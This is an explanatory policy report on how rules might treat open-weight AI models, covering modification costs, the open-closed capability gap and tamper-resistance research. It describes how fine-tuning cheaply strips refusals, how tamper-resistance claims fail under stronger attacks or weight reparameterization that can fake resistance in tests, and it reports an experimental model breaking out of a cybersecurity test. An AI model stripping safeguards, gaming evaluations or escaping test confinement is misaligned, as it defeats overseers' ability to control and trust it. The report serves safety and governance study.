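# What should AI rules regulate when released model weights can be cheaply modified?

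## What could a rule apply to once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Well-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, and Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights private, and customers only send requests and receive answers. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also modify them, usually for far less than the original training cost, so the public may use a different version from the one a regulator tested.

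Open-weight models are also no longer far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the benchmark score of each major open release and looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026 the open leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood where Claude Fable 5.1 had stood 93 days earlier. (Closed labs may have got there sooner with models they kept private.)

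A rule for models with public weights has to specify which versions of a model it covers. It could cover only the exact file that the developer published, that file and any modified versions that remain close to it, or everything that someone could make from it for a given amount of money.

### Weights and what people do to them

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means 2.8 trillion weights. A checkpoint is one exact, saved set of weights. Changing one weight technically produces a different checkpoint, even if nobody could tell the two apart in use.

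People modify a model's weights in several ways. Fine-tuning adjusts them through further training, for instance on text in a language that the developer neglected. A 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, also lists quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision; pruning, which removes some of them; and merging, which combines several models into one. None of these three methods needs new data, and all three typically take much less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

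Fine-tuning comes in two forms that produce very different files. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and saves a checkpoint as large as the original. The cheaper form freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, most often by the method introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, has square tables of weights with 12,288 rows and columns, each holding about 151 million numbers. For one such table, W₀, LoRA leaves the weights unchanged and trains two thin tables, U (12,288 by 4) and V (4 by 12,288), which together hold about 98,000 numbers. The altered model computes with W₀ + UV. For GPT-3 as a whole, this cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

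The small file is useless without the original 350 gigabytes of weights. But the modifier can also add the two together once and save the result as an ordinary full checkpoint, in which every entry of the adapted tables may have changed. This makes it hard to draft a definition, because the same modification looks tiny if you count the numbers the modifier trained and large if you count the numbers that ended up different.

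*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports experiments in which add-ons did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its attempts, they kept up even when their thin tables were only one number wide. They did worse when the dataset exceeded their capacity, as happens in training that resembles the model's original, general training. So people may distribute a targeted change as a small file, but they will more likely release a broad upgrade as a full checkpoint.

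In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard open-source definition requires. That omission hampers researchers who want to know what a model learned from, but it hardly affects someone modifying the model, who starts from the finished weights and can skip the expensive initial training.

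### Capabilities and safeguards

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful use of a capability. Some safeguards are outside the model, like filters that scan requests and answers. Others are in the weights, mainly the trained tendency to refuse certain requests.

A developer can publish filters along with the weights, but disabling them is trivial for anyone who runs the model, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Safeguards built into the weights remain after release, but they too are much easier to remove from open models than from closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

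One explanation is that safety training often changes less than it seems to. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little more fine-tuning can bring a hidden capability back. If that is right, a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it, even though a test of the published file would record a refusal. With enough data and computing power, however, further training does add new abilities.

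Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that someone who modifies a model can raise risk by compromising its safety features or by improving its capabilities. Neither requires bad intent. For example, a company that makes a model better at legitimate chemistry may also make it better at harmful chemistry.

### Release cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, OpenAI could not have undone the release in the same way. People download that model more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop them from using or sharing their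 copies.

Removing the file from the main hosting sites does not remove those copies. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central operator who could receive a complaint. NTIA adds that large models tend to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can receive legal demands. Kimi K3 would take up about 5.6 terabytes at the two bytes per weight that GPT-3's file size implies, and few people have the hardware to run a model that large at home. This slows the spread of the largest models but not of smaller ones.

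After release, the developer also cannot see who uses the model or for what, and it cannot cut anyone off. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that open weights will probably need a different regulatory regime for these reasons, but opposes a ban. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that everything done before release matters more. A regulator therefore has to get most of what it wants from the original developer before the weights are released.

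### Why a rule needs a defined object

Suppose a law requires a safety evaluation of "the model". If that means only the published file, the evaluator tests that file. If it also includes what other people could turn the file into, the evaluator has to try some modifications, or at least estimate their effect. The two evaluations cost different amounts and can give opposite results for the same release.

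The definition also determines who has duties. An upstream developer trains and releases the original model, and a downstream modifier alters a model that someone else developed. Until someone decides whether the altered version is still the original model, neither knows who must document it or answer for it. Williams and colleagues warn that modification can make rules on upstream developers ineffective. Even if a developer does everything the rules require, a modifier may undo it soon afterwards.

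A rule could also set out which modifications restart legal duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper on the EU's AI law, observes that businesses must anticipate which modifications will trigger new obligations. They can do that only if the threshold is clear. Restarting the duties after any change to the weights would require a hobbyist who quantized a model to fit a laptop to evaluate it again, but if no change restarted them, a developer could submit a version without the worrying abilities for testing and add them afterwards.

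In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a new one. They mention the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced. Since technical facts alone won't settle the question, a regulator has to choose a point, and should base that choice on how it affects testing and responsibility.

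### Checkpoint, neighborhood, reachable set

The notation here is this report's own. Write θ₀ for the released checkpoint and θ for any model that might be compared with it.

- **The released checkpoint** is θ₀ itself. A rule with this object covers exact copies and nothing else.
- **The fine-tuning neighborhood** is every θ with D(θ, θ₀) ≤ d. D is a chosen measure of distance between two models, and d is the greatest distance that still counts as close.
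- **The reachable set**, R_B(θ₀), is every θ that someone can make from θ₀ at cost ≤ B. B is the modification budget: the compute, money, data and skill that the modifier is assumed to have.

Nearly all the difficulty in defining the neighborhood comes from choosing D. It could measure how far the weights moved, how much effort the modifier spent, or how differently the two models behave, and these measures can disagree badly. A small change to the weights might stop the model from refusing anything, while quantization changes almost every weight but is usually meant to preserve behavior. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest either measuring the behavioral difference directly or estimating it from things that are easier to measure, such as the compute and data used in fine-tuning. They leave the choice of d to policymakers.

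A model θ belongs to the reachable set R_B(θ₀) if someone can produce it from θ₀ within the budget B, even if it behaves nothing like θ₀. The set grows over time, even though the released file stays the same. If B is a sum of money, cheaper chips enlarge the set. Better training methods enlarge it whatever unit B is measured in. Nobody can list all its members, so an evaluator can only search for the worst one by trying modifications.

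The two ideas overlap in one case, when D measures effort in compute. The neighborhood is then a reachable set whose budget lists only compute. A full budget also includes conditions such as whether the modifier has the right data or knows how to use it.

### Model A and three changes

A hypothetical example makes the definitions easier to compare. A developer trained Model A with 2×10²⁶ FLOP and then published the weights. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and training compute is usually measured by the total number of them. Three people download Model A, and each makes one change.

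Change 1 removes the model's refusals with 10²⁰ FLOP and teaches it nothing new. Change 2 specializes the model in one field with 4×10²⁴ FLOP. Change 3 continues its general training with 4×10²⁵ FLOP, which improves its abilities in general. These amounts are assumptions, and experiments are needed to measure how much compute real modifications use. FLOP is a convenient unit partly because some laws use it to set their thresholds.

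We convert FLOP to dollars by assuming that one chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. One chip therefore performs 1.44×10¹⁸ operations in an hour (3,600 seconds), and the cost of a computation is its FLOP divided by that figure, multiplied by $2.

| | FLOP | Share of Model A's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Model A | 2×10²⁶ | 100% | 139 million | about $280 million |
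| Change 1: remove refusals | 10²⁰ | 0.00005% | 69 | about $140 |
| Change 2: specialize | 4×10²⁴ | 2% | 2.8 million | about $5.6 million |
| Change 3: continue general training | 4×10²⁵ | 20% | 28 million | about $56 million |

The assumed speed of 400 trillion operations per second per chip is realistic. Chips never reach their advertised peak speed in training because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Engineers call the fraction they reach utilization. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses utilization for the same conversion and cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports exactly the assumed speed for each Nvidia H100 chip, at 41% utilization. The AI company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on newer chips with a much higher peak. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 18–21% utilization, or about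 400–470 trillion operations per second per chip.

The price assumed in the table is low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Even the lower of these would raise every cost in the table by 37%. Newer chips cost far more to rent. Nvidia's B300 was $10.85 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At Beam's speeds, that makes each operation roughly five times as expensive as assumed.

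Real projects also waste chip time. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days on Beam's pretraining, the initial general stage, which comes to about 3.2 million chip-hours. The method used for the table would have predicted 2.3 million. Crashes, restarts and other interruptions account for much of the difference. Staff, data and failed attempts would add further costs. The dollar figures could therefore be off by a factor of several, but the ratios between them are much more reliable. Change 1 costs one two-millionth of what Model A did at any price and speed, as long as the same ones are applied to both.

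Conversely, a small percentage can be a large amount of compute. Change 2 uses only 2% of Model A's training compute, but that is more than Beam's entire pretraining, which took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP by the Beam report's rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token of text.

A rule about the released checkpoint covers none of the three modified models, while a rule about a neighborhood covers some of them, depending on D. Change 1 is by far the closest to the original when distance is measured by effort, and Change 3 is the furthest. If distance is measured by behavior instead, Change 1 could be almost any distance from the original, depending on which requests are compared. The altered model would respond to ordinary questions as Model A does, but it would answer harmful requests that Model A declined.

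The reachable set depends on the modifier's budget. With $1,000, a modifier can make only Change 1. With $10 million, the set also includes a model with Change 2 and a model with both changes, since removing the refusals adds only $140. With $100 million, one modifier could make all three changes in succession. The idea stops being useful at about $280 million, because a modifier could train a rival to Model A from scratch for that much, and the set would then include many models that don't depend on the released weights.

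## How cheaply can safeguards be removed and capabilities added?

The Model A example assumed that removing a model's refusals costs about $140 and that adding abilities costs millions. Published experiments support the low figure for removal. The cost of adding an ability depends on the ability. Some gains have taken a few dollars of computing, and others have taken a tenth as much computing as the original training.

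### Removing refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples meant to undermine its safety training. The training cost less than $0.20 and compromised the model's safeguards, according to Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The attack also worked on Llama 2, whose weights are public.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a governance paper, describes removal as "far cheaper" when the weights are public. The early prices don't show this, since the best-known figure for an open-weight model is higher than $0.20. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues spent just under $200 on computing to remove safeguards from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. Its refusal rate fell to roughly 1%, according to Hadley's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel. At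 the rate used for Model A, $200 buys about 1.4×10²⁰ FLOP, close to the 10²⁰ assumed for Change 1.

Dollar figures for newer models are scarce, and Hadley's July 2026 article still relies on those from 2023. More recent findings are about how long removal takes. Gomes reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove safeguards in minutes. Hadley writes that people have stripped safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that researchers have removed safeguards in a targeted way from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

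A model that large doesn't necessarily take more computation to modify than a smaller one. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token of text, fewer than half as many as Llama 2-Chat 70B, so the same amount of fine-tuning would take less than half the computation by the rule of thumb used for Beam. But the modifier still needs enough memory for all trillion weights, about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, whereas the Llama experiment ran on one graphics card. Hadley also says that removal gets harder as models grow. The price for a model of Kimi K2's size is thus probably above $200, but the $5.6 million assumed for Change 2 is 28,000 times that amount.

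Hadley's organization, Tech Against Terrorism, sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism, allowed one attempt per request, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Overall, 57% of the responses were full refusals. Two of the models were community-made versions of open-weight models with the safety training removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The article does not give separate rates for the unmodified originals, so the 57% is only a rough baseline.

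In the same test, with safeguards intact, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason for a request changed from causing harm to doing research, although the technical content stayed the same. Someone who wants dangerous help can therefore sometimes get it by claiming a research purpose, without modifying the model.

Hadley reports that stripping a model's safeguards can measurably degrade its performance and that the outcome is uncertain for the largest models, but gives no percentages. Official evaluations don't settle how much ability a stripped model keeps either. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested no stripped versions for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily people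 can misuse the model through prompts.

Before releasing a model, developers could themselves try to strip its safeguards. As of July 2026, Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such an attempt.

For some tasks, there are few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused during ten tasks that required developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). SaferAI, a nonprofit, found that the unmodified model refused none of its cyber or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Cheap removal matters most when the original safeguards worked well, so Change 1 would make almost no difference on tasks like these.

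Once one person has paid to remove Model A's safeguards and published the result, everyone else can get Change 1 by downloading it, without any skill in fine-tuning. Stripped models circulate on the same public repositories as the originals, and *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) draws on 8,608 repositories to study the distribution of safety-modified models. A regulator who sets the modification budget based on what each user could do alone will therefore set it too low.

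Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless data also degrades safety training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records might release a version that refuses fewer harmful requests, and would not know unless it repeated the safety tests. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may also lack the access or information they need to find and reduce the risks they have created.

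### Adding capabilities

Improvements in different abilities are hard to compare because five extra percentage points on a math test may represent more progress than five on a test of general knowledge. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect.

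Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a modifier then raises its score on some benchmark from p to p*. Let C′ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches p* without the modification. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

With a gain of 5, the modified model does as well on that benchmark as an unmodified model trained with five times the compute. A gain of 1 means no improvement.

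Schick and colleagues made Toolformer by fine-tuning GPT-J to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. GPT-J took about 1.5×10²² FLOP to train. Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 3.1×10²³ FLOP, or about 21 times as much, on tests of facts, math and dates. Davidson and colleagues therefore estimate that the improvement was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. This is a minimum because Toolformer did better than GPT-3 rather than matching it. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with seven times its training compute, so the gain was more than 7. Translation did not improve significantly, even with a translation tool, so the gain there was 1.

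The fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of GPT-J's training compute. At the rate used for Model A, that costs about $14.

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for other techniques. The table shows some of them, with the one-time compute each technique needs as a share of the original training compute, and the compute needed to answer as a multiple of what the unmodified model uses.

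| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, math and dates | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning to browse the web (WebGPT) | over 13 on question answering | about 0.01% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other language tests | about 0.31% | 1× |
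| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and math text | about 5 in science and engineering; over 67 in math | about 10% | 1× |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing the best with a trained checker | over 26 on a math test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
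| Running the model inside an agent program (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80× |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute, either for fine-tuning or when the model was used.

The last two techniques do not change the weights. Someone can therefore improve performance greatly while running the exact file the developer released, and a rule based on changes to weights would not cover this. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own.

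For Model A, 1% of training compute would be 2×10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.8 million. With a gain of 5, the result would match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, but only on the benchmark in question. Training that second model would cost about $1.4 billion.

Those figures are rough and may overstate what a modifier would gain today. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They calculated the gains from other researchers' published results, and they say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Researchers are also more likely to publish techniques that worked. The models in those studies were far smaller than Model A, and it is unclear how the gains change with scale. For step-by-step reasoning, the paper's appendix reports smaller gains in more recent models. Current models are also already trained in tool use and reasoning, so a modifier can't get the full benefit of teaching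 those skills again.

The percentages don't carry over to larger models either, because the cost of fine-tuning depends on the size of the model and the amount of new data, not on how long the developer trained the original. The estimates also leave out labor, which could easily cost more than the $14 of computing.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, is a much more recent case. Z.ai improved its coding and agent abilities solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then delayed releasing the weights because the model had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat two leading closed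 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to develop exploits.

So post-training can still add a lot, even to a strong model, but the gain varies between two tests in the same field. The case says less about what an outsider could do. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 had the same starting weights as Z.ai, but not its staff or its practice environments. (OpenAI tried to measure the worst that outsiders could do with gpt-oss by training the model toward dangerous abilities itself.)

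### Why removal is more predictable

Adding an ability sometimes costs less than removing a safeguard, as with the $14 spent on Toolformer and the $200 spent on Llama 2-Chat 70B. The models differ greatly in size, but the larger difference is in how reliably the spending produces the intended result. Removing refusals only requires changing whether the model answers. If safety training is mostly a thin wrapper, as Jain and colleagues found, the model already has the underlying knowledge.

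Someone who adds an ability has to supply what the model lacks. This is relatively easy for math or software, because a computer can check many of the answers and the model can practice on a large scale. Practice is slow and expensive when checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment. The person modifying the model also can't be sure in advance that the training will work, as Toolformer's failure in translation shows.

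If a regulator sets a modification budget of $1,000, an evaluator can reasonably assume that somebody will use it to remove the refusals of a small or medium-sized model. Whether the same budget is enough to add a dangerous ability depends on the field and the starting model, and the evaluator can find out only by experiment.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Removing a model's refusals doesn't add capabilities, so the danger of the resulting model depends mainly on what the original could already do. Closed models usually reach a given level of capability first, with monitoring by their developers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

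Several groups have measured this lag. The research organization Epoch AI collects its findings in *Open-weight models*, and its latest result on hacking ability is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Published | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | about 4 months |
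| CAISI | July 2026 | general (GLM-5.2) | about 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

The estimates use different tests and models, so the table can't show a precise trend. For general ability, the best open model has stayed roughly three to six months behind the best closed one. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from the 6–10 months seen through most of 2025, but it warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry's later figure of six to seven months suggests that they had not done so by the summer, because counting back that far from GLM-5.3's announcement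 gives January or February, before the jump.

A lead of a few months can mean a substantial difference in ability. Mozilla measures models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person, and estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a model with a 4.4-month lead can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would succeed half the time on tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, which would close the gap if it continued.

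In a joint AISI and CAISI evaluation that Hadley describes, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. Even so, open models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

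### Documented harm

There is little public evidence of harm from modified models. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, with links to more than 70 deaths. But the count covers at least 11 AI tools, and Hadley does not say how many cases, if any, involved a model with its safeguards removed.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), which examines the criminal use of uncensored models, says that little work has been done to understand these models and that the biggest obstacle is finding them. Prosecutions also come months or years after the conduct. The lack of cases is therefore only weak evidence that the harm is rare.

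There are also reasons to expect that most people will never misuse these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern. People who use the ready-made versions with safeguards already removed don't need that skill, but they would still need a motive for misuse.

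Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in the same journal as Hadley that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and accessible technology, and that generative AI does more to make their work efficient than to transform it. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this, but replies that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap, simple and accessible. That may be true of small models but not of the largest, though someone in a country that tolerates it could offer a stripped version of a large model as an online service. Hadley's argument is about what terrorists would find attractive, and it doesn't show that they have adopted stripped models.

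Some people have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Security researchers use models without guardrails, and police may use them to simulate attacks, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In summer 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, as Hall reports, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

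## Can safeguards be made to survive modification?

Refusal training is easy to undo because the model keeps the abilities it is trained not to use. Developers can make safeguards more durable by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns the ability, or by suppressing the ability and arranging the weights so that later fine-tuning restores it slowly or poorly. But Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work "sufficiently onerous". Tamper resistance is a measure of how much work it takes to undo the safeguards.

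### Leaving material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test of data filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on the full dataset and some on filtered versions. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, they tried to keep out biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. They measured how much of this biology the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions.

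The filter built by O'Brien and colleagues starts with a keyword search, using terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those that seem to teach the unwanted material. The strictest version skips the classifier and drops everything the search flags, about 8.4% of the documents used in pretraining. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. On WMDP-Bio questions asked without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

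O'Brien and colleagues then tried to add the missing knowledge to the filtered models. They fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text on the subject, over 10,000 steps (a step is one update of the weights), and report substantial resistance throughout. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. The effect of filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the best of the safeguards added after pretraining. So a company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents is unlikely to add the missing knowledge by accident.

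A user can still give a filtered model the missing information at the time of use. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant biology paper before each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a later training stage that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked this and worked well alongside filtering. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without a model, but this is less reassuring when the user is a novice who would struggle to understand or apply it.

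Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise facts. They leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. They also cite a finding that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. The best-tested defense may therefore not help against exploit development, the ability that led Z.ai to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

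O'Brien and colleagues' models were weak by current standards, but there is some evidence that filtering has more effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents, because a mostly harmless document can contain a few sentences of unwanted material. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale, up to 5 billion parameters, while other abilities changed little.

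The figure of 7,000 describes the model's lack of medical knowledge at release. Teaching it medicine afterward would not necessarily take 7,000 times as much work, because fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on the language and much of the related science.

### Making the ability hard to restore

The best-known method for slowing an attacker is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. The paper tested TAR's biosecurity version against 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and reported progress. It also reported that resistance varied with the type of fine-tuning and depended on which attacks the developer had simulated.

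Other methods target the training process. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) restructures a finished model so that fine-tuning takes longer and levels off at a worse result, with almost no overhead in ordinary use. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) relies on training speed depending on certain mathematical properties of the weights, which a developer can change without changing the model's answers.

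The strongest recent result comes from combining suppression with filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) again used medicine as the unwanted subject. They removed the fifth of the training data most related to medicine and used part of it as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on these examples, which made the model worse at predicting medical text.

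The researchers then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the level of one trained on everything. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. A model whose knowledge was removed after pretraining by a standard method needed only 0.15 million. The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model. Suppression did little harm to general ability.

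These are large ratios between very small numbers. By the rule of thumb used for Beam, 2.09 million tokens is about 1.3×10¹⁶ FLOP. At the rate used for Model A, that takes half a minute on one chip and costs two cents. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model had lost its advantage over one with token-level filtering by the end of the longest attack. Glarou and Jaggi say their results do not establish that the trend continues in larger models or for truly hazardous abilities.

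### Claims that failed under other tests

Research on new defenses often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples or steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues find that the best methods last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. The results differ partly because each group has chosen its own attacks and measures.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. They searched over 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack, and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, one model lost most of its knowledge, so its answers to harmful requests would have been of little use.

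Every model, including five with special defenses, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general knowledge test, before any attack, from 45% to about 18%. In a smaller trial, a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93, so size alone gave no protection.

Some defenses worked against a weaker attack. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, tuning one defense cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. Against the full attack, every version they tuned this way still scored at least 0.82. Such a defense might stop someone from weakening the safeguards by accident, but not someone determined to remove them.

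Hossain and colleagues did not test data filtering, but two other groups did. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) tested the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. A model can have several mathematically equivalent forms that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In a test of 293 updates on WMDP-Bio, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions it trained on, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. After a conversion to a faster-learning form, which takes little compute, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Converting the unfiltered model to a slower-learning form made it learn more slowly than the original filtered model.

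Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for this, but their evidence is limited. They ran each test three times, for far fewer steps than O'Brien and colleagues, and on questions held back from training the converted filtered model still trailed the unfiltered one, 54% to 60%. They do show that the measured speed can change with the form of the model even when what it knows stays the same. A developer could use a conversion like this to make an unfiltered model look resistant in a test without removing anything from it.

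They also give a more general argument. Suppose a developer promises that restoring an ability will take at least B updates, on the grounds that the model contains no information about the subject. Every equivalent form contains the same information, so the promise has to hold for all of them:

B ≤ the number of updates needed by the fastest-learning equivalent form.

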